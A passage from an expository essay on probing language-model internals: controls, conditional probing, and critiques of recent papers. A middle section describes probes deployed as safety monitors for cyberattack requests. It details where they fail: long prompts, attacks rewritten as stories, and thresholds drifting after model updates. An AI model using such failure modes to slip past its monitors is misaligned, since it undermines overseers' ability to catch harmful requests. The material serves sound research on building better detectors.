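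The right control depends on which correlated property is the most likely alternative explanation. *Excess Separability* (2026) uses probes to detect whether a model saw benchmark questions during training. The questions the model saw may differ in style from those it did not, so the paper requires a comparison with the strongest classifier that uses only surface differences, as well as a task with random labels. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) shuffles the training labels to measure how well a probe does with no real pattern to learn. It also tests a compressed projection of the representation, but notes that this is not a chance baseline because the projection keeps some of the original information. A good score on the projection is therefore no reason to doubt the probe.

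No probe can establish that a representation lacks information about a property, but for some purposes it is enough to know that a particular probe family extracts almost none. For example, if only a linear layer reads the representation, it doesn't matter what a deeper network could extract from it.

### More accessible or newly computed

A claim that a property is more accessible in one layer than in another has to name the probe family and the amount of data, since changing either can change the ranking. A claim that a network computed a property also requires a measure of ease. No layer can hold more information about the property than the input does, so the claim has to mean that the network made the property easier to extract than it was from the input.

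Several controls help establish this, and He and colleagues list what each of theirs can rule out. Probing the model before training separates distinctions that were already readable from those that training made readable. Probing the counts of words in the prompt shows how much can be learned from the words without the network. Probing a matrix of random numbers of the same size shows how well the classifier can fit features unrelated to the task.

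Conditional probing gives the most direct measure of what a representation R adds to a baseline B, such as the word vectors in the embedding layer. But the older method of probing R and B separately is sometimes sufficient. A probe that receives both vectors can ignore B, so the best one predicts at least as well as the best probe on R alone:

H_V(Y|B,R) ≤ H_V(Y|R).

Subtracting both sides from H_V(Y|B) gives

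I_V(R→Y | B) ≥ I_V(R→Y) − I_V(B→Y).

Conditional probing estimates the left side, and the method Hewitt and colleagues call baselined probing estimates the right side. If separate probes show a clear gain over the baseline, the conditional gain is at least as large, so conditional probing matters most when separate probes show little gain or a loss.

### Used now or learned later

A researcher has to intervene on a model to show that it uses a property, and the probe's weights may not indicate what to change. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) classified three kinds of failure by language models on medical questions. Probe weights classified 51.2% of cases correctly, and vectors made by contrasting groups of examples classified 51.5%, compared with 34.6% for a random control. The two methods were about equally accurate but used clearly different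 directions, so accuracy could not identify which direction to intervene on.

Probes are more informative about whether a model would learn to use a property during further training. Lovering and colleagues found that this depends on how easy the property is to extract compared with competing properties.

### Probes as detectors

Developers also use probes to monitor models while they run, for example to flag requests for help with a cyberattack. The probe is then an outside program that reads the model's activations, so it doesn't matter whether the model's later layers use the same information. The neuron with no outgoing weights that Sutter and colleagues imagined would detect a subject's gender perfectly, even though it can't affect the model's output. A probe can even rely on a correlated property, as long as the correlation holds in the data it monitors.

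Information content limits how well any detector can do on a given kind of data, and usable information measures how well a particular probe family can do on it. Neither predicts how well a detector will do when the data changes, and such changes are hard to avoid because users send requests that the developer did not anticipate.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe Google DeepMind research that informed the probes now deployed with Gemini. They trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. The table gives error rates in per cent. The long prompts surround a request with code from software repositories, and the rewritten attacks are requests that another model turned into stories.

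| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Rewritten attacks missed | Harmless short prompts flagged | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over all tokens | 13.69 | 99.13 | 47.56 | 1.05 | 0.5 |
| Attention | 9.98 | 87.88 | 43.39 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Attention, with long prompts in training | 9.40 | 1.34 | 35.50 | 0.6 | 1.17 |
| Attention within short windows | 8.58 | 3.03 | 42.46 | 0.7 | 1.23 |

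The linear probe looks only slightly worse than the others on short attacks, but it misses nearly all long ones. An obvious reason is that it averages scores over the whole prompt. Suppose an attack contains 100 tokens that score +10 each, every harmless token scores −1, and the probe flags any prompt with an average above zero. In a 200-token prompt the average is 4.5, so the probe flags the attack. In a prompt of a million tokens the average is about −0.999, so the probe misses it.

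The attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight than others, but it still failed on long prompts. The probe in the last row computes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and takes the highest result. Although it trained only on short prompts, it caught 97% of the long attacks. So the information was still in the activations, and most of the attention probe's failure came from how it combined them. Including long prompts in training worked slightly better on the long attacks but made training 22 times as expensive.

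No probe was best on every test, and all four missed more than a third of the rewritten attacks. A single accuracy figure or a test set that resembled the training data would have hidden this.

#### When the model changes

A detector also needs a threshold, the score above which it raises an alarm. Developers often judge detectors by the area under the ROC curve, which depends only on how the detector ranks examples. If an update to the model raises every score by the same amount, the ranking stays the same but false alarms increase. For example, if the scores of harmless prompts follow a normal distribution and the threshold allows 1% false alarms, raising every score by half a standard deviation increases the false-alarm rate to 3.4%.

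*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) found this pattern in real models. Ordinary updates changed the false-alarm rate of existing probes but barely changed the area under the curve, so checking the ranking missed most of the failures. Checking for any shift in the data caught most of them, but also flagged about half of the harmless updates. Measuring the false-alarm rate on a trusted set of harmless prompts worked better. Resetting the threshold on such prompts returned the average rate to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target.

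#### Whether a probe is the best detector

A probe can detect a property well but add little to what can be learned from the model's output. In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), the model's confidence in its own output detected hallucinations about as well as a probe, or better, in every model with more than 410 million parameters. A probe still has an advantage when a developer wants to block an answer before the model writes any of it. Steering with these probes did not correct the hallucinations in any of the seven models tested, which limits their use for fixing a model but not for warning of hallucinations.

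### An invented audit

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a language model distinguishes false statements from true ones. The numbers here are illustrative. The auditor has 2,000 test statements, half of them false, and averages each layer's vectors over the words of a statement. At a middle layer, a linear probe for "this statement is false" is right 95% of the time, and a deeper probe is right 97%. The auditor trains the same kind of linear probe on the embedding layer, where it gets 70%, and on the middle layer of an untrained copy of the model, where it gets 68%.

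It follows that information about falsity is present in the middle layer. For a property with two equally common values, a probe with error rate e gives the lower bound

I(Y;R) ≥ 1 − h(e), where h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e).

The linear probe's 5% error rate gives a bound of 0.71 bits, and the deeper probe's 3% gives 0.81. The difference is unlikely to be noise, since the linear probe made 100 errors and the deeper one made 60 on the same statements.

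This result covers only statements like those in the dataset. If someone made the statements false by swapping in unusual names, the probe may be detecting unusual names. The auditor should measure how well a classifier does using only text features such as word counts and length, and then test the probes on reworded statements. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), which trained both linear and deeper classifiers to recognise true statements, concludes that models' representations of truthfulness rely on superficial resemblance. A probe that still worked on new topics and phrasings would be much better evidence that the model encodes falsity itself.

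The embedding layer's word vectors, taken in order, determine the whole statement, so the 70% score does not show that the layer lacks the information the probe missed. Averaging the vectors discards their order, and a linear probe can extract only part of what remains.

The scores show that falsity is more accessible to a linear probe in the middle layer than in the embedding layer, at least with this much training data. The auditor would need learning curves and a second probe family to claim more.

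There is also good evidence that training made falsity easier to extract. The untrained copy has the same architecture and receives the same words, but the probe does 27 points worse on it. If the cross-entropies show the same pattern as the accuracies, the inequality above guarantees a conditional gain over the averaged word vectors. It is less clear what the network computed. If a simple classifier that counts pairs of neighbouring words also reached 95%, the middle layer might only encode which words occur together. If that classifier stayed near 70%, it would be more plausible that the network had computed something about the facts.

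The audit doesn't show that the model uses this information. To test that, the auditor could ask the model whether each statement is true and switch the encoded value from true to false while it answers. If the model uses the information, its answer should change from "yes" to "no", and its answers to other questions about the statement should stay the same.

To predict whether the model would learn to use falsity, the auditor must compare it with another feature the model could use instead. Suppose a developer plans to fine-tune the model to reject false statements, and the false statements in the training data are usually longer than the true ones. The auditor would compare the description lengths of falsity and of statement length, then fine-tune copies of the model on datasets with different numbers of short false statements and long true statements.

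For a monitor, 95% accuracy may be far too low. Suppose the probe misclassifies 5% of true statements and 5% of false ones, and only 1% of statements in actual use are false. Out of 10,000 statements, it flags 95 of the 100 false ones and 495 of the 9,900 true ones, so only 16% of its flags are correct. The auditor would have to choose a threshold based on how many false alarms are acceptable, then measure how many false statements the probe still catches in data from actual use.

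### How recent papers describe their measurements

Current guidance mostly matches claims to evidence in the same way. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, accepts probing for establishing that information is present, comparing layers, suggesting hypotheses and giving early warnings. It rightly warns against using probes alone to claim that a model uses a property, that a property is absent or that a model is safe. The survey is less accurate when it says that an expressive probe can score well by exploiting noise even if the representation contains no information about the property. That can happen on a small test set, as the survey later acknowledges, but without such information no probe can keep beating chance when tested on enough new examples.

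Some papers still describe ease of extraction as an amount of information. *Is One Layer Enough?* (Rezaei Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger, 2026) studied six models that predict labels for new rows of a table from a set of labelled rows. It trained logistic regression on each layer's representations of the new rows and used the regression's score "as an approximation to the mutual information" with the label. But the score is an area under the ROC curve, which isn't measured in bits, and a linear probe can miss most of the information in a representation.

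The results of Rezaei Balef and colleagues support the claim that later layers make the label easier for a linear probe to extract. They conclude that each layer adds new features while preserving the old ones, which could suggest that information about the label increases. That cannot happen in some of their models, such as TabPFN v1, which keep a single vector for each row. Once the labelled rows are fixed, each layer computes a new row's vector from that row's previous vector, so its mutual information with the label cannot increase. They describe another experiment more accurately, as a difference between decoders. When they trained a separate decoder for each layer, early layers already gave good predictions, although the model's original decoder did poorly on them. They conclude that the early representations are good enough for prediction but not yet aligned with the original decoder.

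Datta, Shatabda and Rahman (2026) choose their terms more carefully in *Frozen but Not Always Accessible*, which examines what information is "accessible" in models trained on DNA. On promoters, the regions where a cell starts to read a gene, probes on the frozen models achieved 95% to 100% of the performance of fine-tuned models. On splice sites, where a cell cuts and rejoins the copied gene, they achieved only 60% to 88%. The gap remained when Datta and colleagues varied the classifier and the way they combined the vectors along the sequence. "Accessible" fits these measurements well, and the researchers acknowledge that some of the gap may come from their readouts rather than missing information.

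Two of their statements go further than the data. In a figure caption, they suggest that tasks on which every probe does poorly are insufficiently represented, but three kinds of classifier are not enough to establish this. They also report that intermediate layers of one model expose splice sites better than the final layer, but the evidence for a difference is weak. The best layer had an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 0.527, with a standard deviation of 0.028, and the final layer had about 0.52. The gap in accuracy was larger, at 64% against about 60%.

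Words such as "retained" and "discarded" cause a similar problem. *What do your logits know?* asked models that handle both images and text whether a picture contained a certain object. A linear probe on the hidden states of Qwen3-VL-8B identified the object's colour with 85% accuracy, where chance was 12%. A linear probe on only the model's scores for "yes" and "no" reached 14%. "Retained" is right for the hidden states, but the second probe's low accuracy doesn't show that the model had discarded the colour by the time it produced those two scores. A nonlinear probe might recover the colour from them better, for example if different colours occupied alternating bands of values. Even a linear probe on the two scores could tell large objects from small ones slightly better than chance, with 56% accuracy.

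The paper says that probing measures whether information is available, not whether the model uses it, but still concludes that such attributes do not in practice change the probability of answering "yes" or "no". Testing that would mean changing one attribute of the pictured object, keeping everything else the same, and comparing the model's answers.

Researchers can also be too confident about where a signal comes from when their probe is simple. *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the hidden states of small language models to predict the scores that a much larger model, DeepSeek-V3, gave to solutions of mathematics and science problems. The classifiers did much better than asking the small models for scores directly, which supports the claim that the hidden states contain information about quality that the small models' answers do not show. Li and colleagues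 also write that the probe's "minimal capacity" ensures that any signal reflects the model's own semantics. This does not follow, because even a linear probe could pick up a solution's length or certain words, and the larger model's scores may depend on both. The final classifiers also included random forests and small MLPs, which are not especially simple. Training the same classifiers on length and word counts alone would show how much of the signal comes from the surface of the text.
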